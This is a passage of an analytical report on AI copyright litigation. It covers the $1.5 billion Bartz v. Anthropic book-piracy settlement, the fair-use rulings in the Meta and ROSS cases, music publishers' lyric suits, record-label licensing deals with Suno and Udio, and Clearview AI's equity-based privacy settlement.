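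Scanning the paper books Anthropic had bought was fair use for a narrower reason. The company destroyed each paper copy and kept one digital copy in its place, so the number of copies stayed the same. Authors earn nothing when the company buys a used book to scan, as with any other used-book sale.

Anthropic argued that it needed the pirated copies for training, which was itself a fair use. The judge rejected this defence because the company had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. It was building a permanent collection of "all the books in the world" and could have bought the books instead. Buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, although a jury might consider it when setting damages.

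In a passage that does not decide the case, he went further and doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. His decision rests on the permanent library, so a company that did this could still argue for fair use, though it would have been unlikely to win in his court.

### From seven million copies to 482,460 works

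On July 17, 2025, Judge Alsup let the three authors' suit go ahead as a class action. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but works had to meet several conditions to be included, and the final list has 482,460 works, about one for every 14 copies.

The libraries held many books in more than one file, and sometimes in more than one edition. The law allows only one award of statutory damages per work, however many copies the infringer makes. The judge also left out Books3, because its file names often did not identify the book. The file name of one book on the philosophy of mathematics, for example, amounted to "math". For LibGen and PiLiMi, Anthropic had also downloaded catalogs with titles, authors and publishers' numbers, which made it possible to list the books.

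Each work also needed an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. It also needed a registration with the US Copyright Office, made within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded the work or within three months of publication. Owners who register in time can claim statutory damages. Others have to prove their actual losses, which for one pirated copy may be little more than the price of the book.

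The registration requirement probably excluded more works than any other condition, because many publishers outside the US have no reason to register there. Several Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the list. Owners of unlisted books keep their claims against Anthropic, but most of them would spend far more on a lawsuit than they could win. The requirement therefore strongly affected the size of the settlement, although it has nothing to do with how much harm the copying caused.

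### The pressure to settle

Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the copying was lawful. A jury chooses the amount within the range, considering the owner's loss and the need for deterrence. Anthropic would have had trouble convincing jurors that it acted innocently. When PiLiMi became available, Mann told colleagues it was "just in time!", and one of them answered "zlibrary my beloved", referring to Z-Library, the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied.

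| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement comes to a little over four times the ordinary minimum and about 2% of the maximum.

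Class certification made these totals possible. Anthropic had pirated six titles by the three authors, so without a class it could have owed them at most $900,000 in statutory damages. In terms of the deterrence formula, certification greatly raised the chance that Anthropic would have to pay for the other books, because few of the copyright owners would have sued alone.

The plaintiffs did not have to file the list of works until September 1, so nobody yet knew how many it would include. Anthropic warned the judge that it could owe $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion, and called the prospect "ruinous". Judge Alsup replied that a court may not refuse to certify a class because the defendant could owe too much. Congress had set the amounts, and he would not accept that "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity".

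Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the certification, saying it put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It told the court that it was losing money and might be unable to get the bond needed to appeal a large verdict, Law360 reported. The request did not stop the case, and the trial on damages was due to start on December 1, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that follows AI copyright suits.

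Authors' groups disagreed about certifying the class. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, the largest US organization of professional writers, said she was "grateful but unsurprised" at the decision, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Authors Alliance (2025), a group that favors wide access to its members' work, sided with Anthropic. It argued that many class members support fair use and that the threat of enormous damages would force a settlement, so important questions about AI would "never be adequately resolved". Judge Alsup had already answered part of this objection by saying that authors who want Anthropic to have their books for free can leave the class and give it a licence.

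His answer does not address the unresolved questions, and Authors Alliance was right about those. Anthropic and the class signed the outline of a deal in late August 2025, about six weeks after certification and before the appeals court had decided whether to hear an appeal. No higher court has reviewed Judge Alsup's view of training or of pirated libraries in this case. Owen Fiss warned of this loss in his argument against settlement.

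It is less clear that the pressure made Anthropic overpay. Judge Alsup had written that the company was liable for all the pirated copies, whether or not it had trained on them. A trial would therefore have been cheaper only if the jury had awarded less than $3,109 a work on average, or if Anthropic had later won on appeal. Both were possible. The judge noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, and a successful appeal against class certification would have removed nearly all the claims. But an award of even a tenth of the maximum for willful infringement would have cost the company $7.2 billion.

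### The terms

Anthropic agreed to pay the $1.5 billion in four installments, according to AI Law Wiki: $300 million by October 2, 2025, another $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 25, 2026, and $450 million by September 25, 2027. The two sides had assumed about 500,000 works at $3,000 each, and Anthropic would have owed more if the list had grown longer than expected. Anthropic gets none of the money back if owners fail to claim it.

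The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It may keep its scans of the books it bought, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*.

In return, the class released its claims over what Judge Alsup called "past AI inputs". The release covers both the pirated library and past copying of the listed books for training, so the books' owners can no longer appeal the ruling that training was fair use. It does not cover anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. It also does not cover outputs, whatever their date, so an author whose book Claude reproduces for a user can still sue.

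The settlement does not license Anthropic to train on the books in future. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, Anthropic doesn't need a licence for copies it has bought, but if an appeals court ruled differently on training in another case, the settlement would not protect Anthropic's later models. Judge Alsup preferred a narrow release of claims. He pointed out that another judge had rejected a settlement over Google's book-scanning project because it released future claims, and that that settlement offered at most about a tenth of what Anthropic is paying per book.

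Anthropic's settlement contains very little about future conduct compared with Meta's. Anthropic has no outside auditor and made no new promise about where it will get its data. But copyright law already forbids the piracy, and if Anthropic did it again, the owners could bring a new suit with strong evidence of willfulness. The payment is therefore less like a fee for permission to pirate books than the lack of conduct terms suggests. The main weakness is that new piracy could go undetected. The public learned the details of Anthropic's downloads because the authors' lawyers obtained its internal messages, and they lose that access when the settlement ends the case.

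### Approval and the objections

Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. By then, owners had filed claims for at least 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Courts consider much lower claim rates normal in class actions. Only 350 owners validly opted out on time, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement, and some have since sued Anthropic themselves.

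Many objectors wanted more money and pointed to the $150,000 maximum. The judge answered that they had not weighed the risk of losing. She added that a multibillion-dollar verdict might have been unconstitutional, a concern another judge had raised when he approved Facebook's face-recognition settlement in Illinois. One class member, Story, complained that the release was too narrow and that Anthropic "simply gets release from liability for past conduct". The judge thought this was an advantage for authors, since they keep their right to sue over later conduct.

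Others asked for non-monetary remedies, including a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books, and the deletion of Anthropic's models. The judge refused because these went beyond both the settlement and what the case could have achieved. A judge reviewing a settlement can approve or reject it but generally cannot add terms. Judge Alsup had also ruled that training was lawful, so the class had little basis for demanding that Anthropic delete its models.

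Anthropic also stated that it had not commercially released any model trained on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. This weakens the argument for deleting its commercial models, but the statement does not mention Books3. Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on parts of all three collections, but he did not say which of those models it released. Experiments on unreleased models could still have helped Anthropic build better ones.

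Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. The judge did not consider those objections because the settlement does not affect their claims. This is legally correct, but it means the owners of most of the pirated books had no say in what may be the only large payment for them. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* welcomes the approval and calls the settlement "historic".

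The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in fees, or 6.8% of the fund, after they had asked first for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. She took what their hours would have cost at their normal rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward them for the risk and the result. Compared with the second request, the award leaves authors and publishers about $86 million more, or nearly $200 for each claimed work.

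### The first payments and the stock-market listing

Payment did not immediately follow the settlement's approval, because class members had until August 19 to appeal and co-owners who disagreed about how to divide an award needed time to reach an agreement. In October, lawyers for both sides told the court that they expected the first payments in the week of November 23 (PayAuthors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2026). *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the money reached authors that week.

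The first payment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the full award. Anthropic's first three installments, which had fallen due by then, total $1.05 billion, also 70% of the settlement. The full award should be about $3,150 a work, slightly more than $1.5 billion divided by the number of works on the list. Fees and costs take about $122 million out of the fund, but the shares of unclaimed works go to the owners who did claim, which roughly offsets the deduction.

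By default, the author and publisher of a trade book split the payment equally, so the author gets about $1,100 now and a little under $500 later. Self-published authors who own all their rights keep the full payment. For educational books, the split depends on the contract.

Anthropic's last payment, of $450 million, was originally due in September 2027. The company's stock-market listing on November 19, 2026, made it due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The earlier deadline reduces the risk to authors that Anthropic will run into financial trouble before it has paid in full. At 5% interest, paying nine months early costs Anthropic about $17 million, which is little compared with the $81 billion it had just raised.

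### The cost of buying the books

One way to judge the size of the $1.5 billion payment is to compare it with what Anthropic would have spent buying the books. Before the company began buying books in 2024, Amodei and its head of training discussed what it would cost to buy everything in LibGen. Judge Alsup did not give their estimate, and wrote only that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books. The table shows what the books would have cost at three assumed average prices, which include any scanning.

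| Average cost per book | The 482,460 listed works | Seven million copies | $1.5 billion as a multiple of the seven million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.8 million | $70 million | 21 |
| $20 | $9.6 million | $140 million | 11 |
| $50 | $24 million | $350 million | 4 |

At $20 a book, Anthropic is paying more than 150 times the cost of the listed works and almost 11 times the cost of all seven million copies. Buying the books would have cost even less than that total, because a buyer would have skipped the duplicates. Piracy would have been cheaper than buying every copy only if the average price were more than $214. Anthropic also bought many of the same titles later, so it has paid for some of them twice.

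In 2021, however, Anthropic could not know that it would have to pay for pirating books. If buying the books would have cost $140 million and pirating them risked a $1.5 billion bill, piracy had the lower expected cost as long as the company put its chance of having to pay below about 9%. Anthropic had raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, a month before the LibGen download. Five million books at $20 each would have used up most of that. Piracy gave the company books it could hardly have afforded at the time, and it paid for them only when it was much richer.

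### The value of the company

The other common comparison is with Anthropic's market value. In early September 2025, days before the $1.5 billion figure became public, the company announced that investors had valued it at $183 billion, which made the settlement 0.8% of its value. At the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the settlement was under 0.09% of that.

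The settlement looked larger to the people who signed it than the later percentage suggests. Anthropic was losing money in 2025, and $1.5 billion was more than a tenth of the $13 billion it had just raised from investors. The maximum of $72 billion was about 40% of the company's value at the time, which explains its talk of ruin better than the 2026 figures do.

Market value matters more for judging what the company gained. If pirated books account for even a thousandth of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion, they were worth $1.75 billion, more than the $1.5 billion it paid. Nobody can measure that share. It may be small, since Anthropic says its released models did not use LibGen or PiLiMi, but performance dropped when the company stopped using pirated books, which suggests they were useful.

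But much of the benefit came from having the books at all, and Anthropic could have gained that benefit lawfully, since Judge Alsup allowed it to train on copies it had bought. Piracy saved it the purchase price and time. The price was probably between $70 million and $350 million, and the settlement is several times that. The time is harder to value. Anthropic had millions of pirated books by the summer of 2021, released the first version of Claude in March 2023, and started buying books only in 2024.

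## Copyright claims and licences since the Anthropic settlement

Copyright owners have kept suing AI companies since Anthropic settled with authors. US suits numbered 60 by the end of November 2025, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*, and 80 by early February 2026, according to UBC Wiki. The July edition of ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) appears to count 128. Some of the increase is procedural. In June 2026, for example, a judge told one group of writers to sue six companies separately instead of together.

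Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* explains why other companies might not settle as Anthropic did, even though piracy claims were a serious risk for all of them. Anthropic could resolve most of its exposure over pirated books in a single deal, but OpenAI faced a dozen cases in New York, brought by news outlets as well as authors, and only some were proposed class actions. OpenAI would have to reach separate agreements with newspapers that want different things.

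### Authors who sued for more

The journalist John Carreyrou, who exposed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, and other writers sued Anthropic and several of its rivals in December 2025. They complained that the settlement would give authors only about 2% of the $150,000 maximum per book. Anyone who wanted to sue Anthropic over a book on the settlement's list first had to leave the class.

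An author who stays in the class shares about $3,100 a book with the publisher. If a lawsuit could end only in the maximum award or nothing, a 2.1% chance of winning would be worth as much, before legal costs. If the award were $750, the ordinary minimum, even an author certain to win would do better in the settlement. The June ruling, described in Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*, makes suing more expensive because Carreyrou's group now has to pursue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, but each company that copied a book can owe its own damages.

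Other authors have sued Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia over training on pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), dated late August, lists those suits as pending. It also lists one case as settled, *Vacker v. Eleven Labs*, in which audiobook narrators sued a synthetic-voice company.

### Why two judges disagreed about market harm

Meta had less reason to settle with authors than Anthropic did, because it had won its main ruling. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and 11 other authors had sued it for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. On June 25, 2025, two days after Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed strong evidence that it harmed the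 market for their books to win, and they had none.

Judge Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm that market. The first was that a model might repeat a book's text, but the tests in the case could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books. The second was that authors might lose fees for training licences. He rejected this argument as circular, because authors are entitled to such fees only if training without a licence is unlawful, which is the question the court has to answer.

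The third possibility was that a model produces so many competing books that people buy fewer of the originals. Judge Chhabria called this market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair-use defence. A reader who wants a typical romance or spy novel might accept one written by a machine. He rejected Judge Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce an enormous number of books with very little effort.

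| Question | Judge Alsup (Anthropic) | Judge Chhabria (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Was downloading pirated books fair use? | No, because Anthropic kept them as a permanent library | Yes, because Meta did it in order to train |
| Do lost licence fees count as harm? | No | No |
| Do competing AI-written books count as harm? | No | Yes, if authors can prove the effect |
| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence in this case |

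Each judge sided with authors on a point where the other did not. Judge Alsup's view of Anthropic's pirated library led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge Chhabria's view of market harm could eventually matter more, because it applies even to a company that bought every book. In *AI Copyright*, the law professor Contreras (2026) sums up the Meta ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly.

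Authors and publishers in three newer suits against Meta have tried to collect the evidence that Kadrey's group lacked. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic how well their models generate literary works and what the companies knew about licensing and the market. A magistrate judge refused the request in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). The plaintiffs can still look for evidence in Meta's files and in book sales. It will be difficult to prove that AI, and Llama in particular, caused a drop in sales, because readers can get machine-written books from many models.

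### The claims that remain against Meta

The Kadrey case continues over how Meta obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The authors suing Meta say it therefore distributed pirated books as well as copying them. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports Meta's reply that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, and that BitTorrent was the only way to get the collection in bulk from the pirate site Anna's Archive.

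If the courts accept this defence, a company that wants books for training could take them from a pirate library and help others take them. That would undo much of the Anthropic settlement's deterrent effect. If the courts reject it, what Meta pays will depend largely on how many authors the case covers, as it did for Anthropic. The law firm McKool Smith reports that the authors asked to redefine their proposed class and to add a claim that Meta contributed to other people's infringement.

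In June 2026 the 13 authors asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. At the end of July, Contreras listed no early appeal in the case and a trial scheduled on the other issues, so an appeals court might not review the ruling until after that trial.

### The first appeal ruling on AI training

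An appeals court has ruled on AI training in another case, though the AI did not generate text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from decisions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

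On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete with it directly. Some law firms had already switched from Westlaw to ROSS.

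ROSS lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. A developer therefore cannot assume that training is fair use just because the product doesn't repeat the text it learned from. But ROSS's only product competed with Westlaw, whereas Claude and Llama also write code and answer questions that have nothing to do with novels. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

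Some defenders of fair use also criticise the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule comes close to meeting that condition, but the objection would help few developers who trained on books, because a novel can be written in many ways.

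The Third Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in California or New York, where most of the large cases are. In New York, OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide its cases without a trial. The group that counted the lawsuits filed a brief opposing the request in October 2026. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that companies now buy and sell licences for AI training, so an author who loses a licence fee suffers real harm.

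That argument has better prospects in New York than it had in California. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the appeals court for New York counted lost licence fees as harm because a working system for buying the licences already existed. Each licence an AI company signs helps plaintiffs show that such a system exists for training too. A settlement that includes a licence can therefore help the next plaintiff, even though it creates no precedent. OpenAI could reply that these deals also pay for other things, such as clean files, fresh news or an end to a lawsuit.

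### The music publishers' claims against Anthropic

Concord, Universal's publishing arm and ABKCO first sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. After learning from the authors' lawsuit that Anthropic had downloaded pirate libraries, they tried to add a piracy claim. *No Bartz II* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that Judge Eumi Lee refused in October 2025. The publishers therefore filed a second suit in January 2026, which covers more than 20,000 songs and also names Dario Amodei and Ben Mann as defendants.

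The music publishers suing Anthropic want more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). That is about the $150,000 maximum for each of roughly 21,000 songs. The rate in the authors' settlement would bring them only about $65 million, so the two sides are unlikely to treat it as the going rate.

On November 4, 2026, Judge Lee dismissed some of the claims in the second suit but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the claims that Claude reproduces lyrics and that the company removed copyright notices from them, but not the claims over training and pirated downloads, which carry most of the risk.

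In the first suit, both sides have asked Judge Lee to rule on fair use. Anthropic says that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that the judge seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use at a hearing on October 21. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about what kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

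The publishers have already obtained an agreement, which the court approved in January 2025, that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics. Anthropic now points out that the second complaint gives no example of an infringing output. The lack of examples is some evidence that the guardrails work, although the publishers say Claude still reproduces lyrics.

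Other music companies have since sued Anthropic. BMG sued over 493 compositions in March 2026, and a hearing on part of that case is due on February 24, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Sony Music and Warner Chappell have accused Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from websites and datasets and of "destructively scanning" printed music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to destructively scan books it had bought. If another judge disagrees, Anthropic could owe money for the method it adopted as the lawful alternative to piracy.

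### Settlements that came with licences

Suno and Udio sell AI systems that generate complete songs from a written description. The three major record companies sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings. By August 2026 they had reached different results, according to Music Business Worldwide.

| Record company | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled, with a licence | Still suing |
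| Warner | Settled, with a licence | Settled, with a licence |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

Universal's October 2025 deal with Udio required the larger change. Udio agreed to replace its open song generator with a subscription service trained on licensed music, and to keep users' songs inside the service. Almost immediately, it stopped letting users download their songs. Subscribers who had paid to make music they could use elsewhere objected, and Udio gave them 48 hours to download their existing songs.

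Warner's deal with Suno, a month later, was looser. Suno promised new models trained on licensed music and said it would retire its old models when the new ones were ready. Paying users could still download songs, up to a monthly limit, but free users could only play and share them. Downloaded songs can compete with human recordings on Spotify and other platforms, and this difference may help explain why Universal is still suing Suno.

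The companies said artists could choose whether the new services may use their voices, names and songs, and would earn money if they agreed. They did not publish the settlement payments, the royalty rates or the formula for dividing the money between labels and artists. The Music Artists Coalition, a lobby group, warned after the Universal deal that musicians might get only scraps. Outsiders cannot assess that warning without the figures.

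The record companies can keep their terms secret because they sued on their own behalf. In the authors' class action, a judge had to approve the terms, so the payment per book and the lawyers' fees are public. Record companies usually own the recordings, so they can settle without asking the musicians or a judge. Their deals also allow Udio and Suno to train future models on the catalogs they have licensed, whereas Anthropic paid for past copying and received no permission for its next model.

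### What companies do differently

Licensing began before the authors' settlement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some nonfiction authors to license their books for three years to an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft. The licence paid $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. These deals may reflect a fear of lawsuits, but the $1.5 billion settlement came too late to have caused them.

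The HarperCollins licence costs $5,000 per book for three years, which is more than the roughly $3,100 Anthropic is paying for each pirated book. The comparison is not exact, since HarperCollins chose the titles and a licence for hundreds of thousands of ordinary books would presumably cost less per book. Still, by that measure, $3,100 is a low price for taking a book without permission.

A developer who relies on Judge Alsup's ruling needs only a copy of each book, so most developers would compare the price of a licence with the price of a copy. At $20 each, the 482,460 books in the settlement would cost $9.6 million. Licences at $5,000 per book would cost $2.4 billion, or 250 times as much. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to stop pirating books but little reason to license them. Anthropic itself bought books instead of licensing them.

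It is hard to tell from the lawsuits whether other developers have stopped using pirate libraries. Anthropic had started looking for books to buy six months before the authors sued, and the Kadrey evidence on fair use dates from before June 2025, so neither record can show how developers reacted to the settlement. Meta's continued defence of BitTorrent suggests that at least one large company still wants courts to declare the practice lawful.

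### Who can afford a licence

In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild said that licensing makes training legal and also lets owners limit how their work appears in a chatbot's answers. A purchased copy gives the author no such control. Licences can also provide regular income, whereas the settlement pays once. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued, said he was "much poorer for this settlement" after two years of work on the case.

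The objection to requiring licences is that only large developers could pay for them. The $124 million Anthropic raised in 2021 would have licensed fewer than 25,000 books at $5,000 each, or bought more than six million copies at $20 each. If courts decide that training requires a licence, a new company could face costs that today's largest developers avoided when they were small.

Although Udio was a start-up, it obtained licences from two of the three major labels, but it had to give up the product it had built. A small developer can offer a share of future revenue instead of cash. Such deals are easier in music, where three companies control most well-known recordings, than in books, where a developer would need to find hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers.

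Some developers cannot get a licence at any price. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for permission to use Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS went out of business during the lawsuit that followed. The Copyright Alliance's argument is weakest here, because an owner that refuses to license its content to rivals is protecting its main business and has no licence fee to lose.

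Creators without a large publisher or label have less to gain from private deals. Tony Justice, an independent country musician, filed proposed class actions against Suno and Udio in June 2025 because the record companies' lawsuits did not cover people like him. A developer that has licensed the major catalogs has little reason to negotiate with thousands of independents unless a court forces it to.

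Licences also don't cover part of the harm that concerned Judge Chhabria. Andrea Bartz, who gave the Anthropic case its name, told NPR that the technology was being used "to essentially try to put us out of a job". If machine-written novels reduce the sales of human ones, they do so for every novelist in the genre. Novelists whose books no company copied have no copyright claim to settle and nothing to license.

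## When the company cannot pay: Clearview AI and Character.AI

Meta and Anthropic could afford their settlements. Many AI companies are young, lose money every month and own little besides software and data, yet their products reach millions of people. Such a company can easily owe more than it has, and it cannot pay any more than that even if the penalty is larger.

### The judgment-proof problem

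Lawyers call a defendant judgment proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) modeled how this affects a company's behavior before any accident happens. A company can lose no more than its assets, so it treats any harm larger than its assets as equal to them.

Suppose a firm worth 10 runs a 10% risk of causing a harm of 100. A precaution costing 3, which the firm could pay for out of its income, would cut the risk to 5%. The precaution prevents an average harm of 5, so it is worth taking, and a rich firm liable for the full harm would take it. But the firm worth 10 can lose at most 10, so the precaution saves it only 0.5 on average, and the firm does not take it. Doubling or tripling the damages would not change that decision. The firm may also start a business that should not exist. If the business earns 6, an average liability of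 1 still leaves a profit, although the average harm is 10.

The legal rule affects how rich a firm has to be before it takes care. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the precaution saves it 5% of its assets, so it needs assets of more than 60 for the precaution to be worthwhile. If a careful firm owes nothing, the precaution removes the entire 10% risk of paying, and assets of just over 30 are enough. A clear standard of care therefore leads some firms to take the precaution when damages alone would not, but a firm worth 10 won't take it under either rule.

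Anthropic was arguably judgment proof when it began downloading pirated books in 2021, because even the ordinary minimum damages for the books in its settlement came to almost three times the money it had just raised. It could pay the authors only because it had grown enormously since.

### A share of Clearview instead of cash

Clearview AI did not grow fast enough to pay a settlement in cash. The company, founded in 2017, copied photographs of people from public websites, measured the faces and sold searches of the database to police forces and retailers. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of the same person. By October 2021 the database held about ten billion images, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020,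 and people in several states sued. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago eventually had 11 cases before her.

The strongest claims relied on the Illinois biometric law under which Facebook had paid $650 million. Clearview's entire estimated value of $225 million would have paid the law's minimum of $1,000 to 225,000 people, less than 2% of the population of Illinois.

The two sides first tried to settle in 2022, but the plaintiffs wanted a substantial payment and Clearview said it could not afford one. The mediator, a retired judge, reviewed the company's finances and believed it. He doubted that Clearview could fund its defense through trial. Some investors also held a security interest in its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would be paid before the class. When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted from the start that the class would need a share of the company. Judge Coleman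 approved the resulting settlement on March 20, 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025).

The class has a right to a sum equal to 23% of Clearview's value, rather than ordinary shares. That sum was $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. Clearview must pay if it lists on the stock market, merges or sells substantially all its assets. A settlement master, the retired judge Sidney Schenkier, manages the right for the class. He can inspect the company's books, interview its managers twice a year and sell the right to an outside investor.

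The class can also choose to take 17% of Clearview's revenue since the approval, an option that expires on September 30, 2027. That would match the $51.75 million only if Clearview took in about $304 million in two and a half years, which is more than the whole company was thought to be worth. The option is probably worth much less than the stake, but it is the only way for the class to get cash without a buyer or a stock-market listing. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* reported the end of the case in May 2025, but class members still could not find out how much they would be paid or when.

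The lawyers receive 39.1% of whatever the class gets. At the 2024 valuation, that leaves about $31.5 million for claimants. The settlement administrator expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, so the average payment would be roughly $250 to $485. Illinois claimants get ten times as much as people in most other states, and those in California, New York and Virginia get five times as much, because their state laws gave them stronger claims.

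### Why the states objected

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). They said it had "severe flaws": class members might never receive any money, the lawyers' share was too high and nothing in the deal restricted Clearview's business. A class member named Lee wrote to the judge that she didn't care whether Clearview went bankrupt and wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped."

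Judge Coleman replied that the class had little legal basis for a nationwide ban. In 2022 Clearview had settled a separate case with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group. That settlement permanently barred it from selling access to most private companies anywhere in the country and barred it from serving Illinois agencies for five years. The judge thought a further order under the Illinois law would add nothing. She also noted that the objecting states did not want to stop police from using the database, and said that any broader limits were a matter for legislatures. Clearview's opt-out program supports her view of the legislatures' role. The 2022 settlement required the program only for Illinois residents, but it had since spread to 12 states as they passed data-protection laws.

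The states' complaint about money is harder to dismiss, because the class now profits from the business it sued. Wainer points out in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview's success depends on the privacy harms at issue. The class's stake in Clearview gains value if more police forces pay for searches and loses value if a state restricts face searches to protect its residents, which leaves some of those residents poorer.

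The 23% stake also gives Clearview little reason to behave differently. A new product that adds $10 million to the company's value still adds $7.7 million for the other owners, so almost anything that was profitable before the settlement is profitable after it. A charge for each new face would have made collecting more faces less attractive. The stake may do more to deter other founders, since Facebook's settlement represented less than 1% of the company. But a founder who expects to keep 77% of a company that could not exist without scraping may well scrape anyway.

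### The suits against Character.AI

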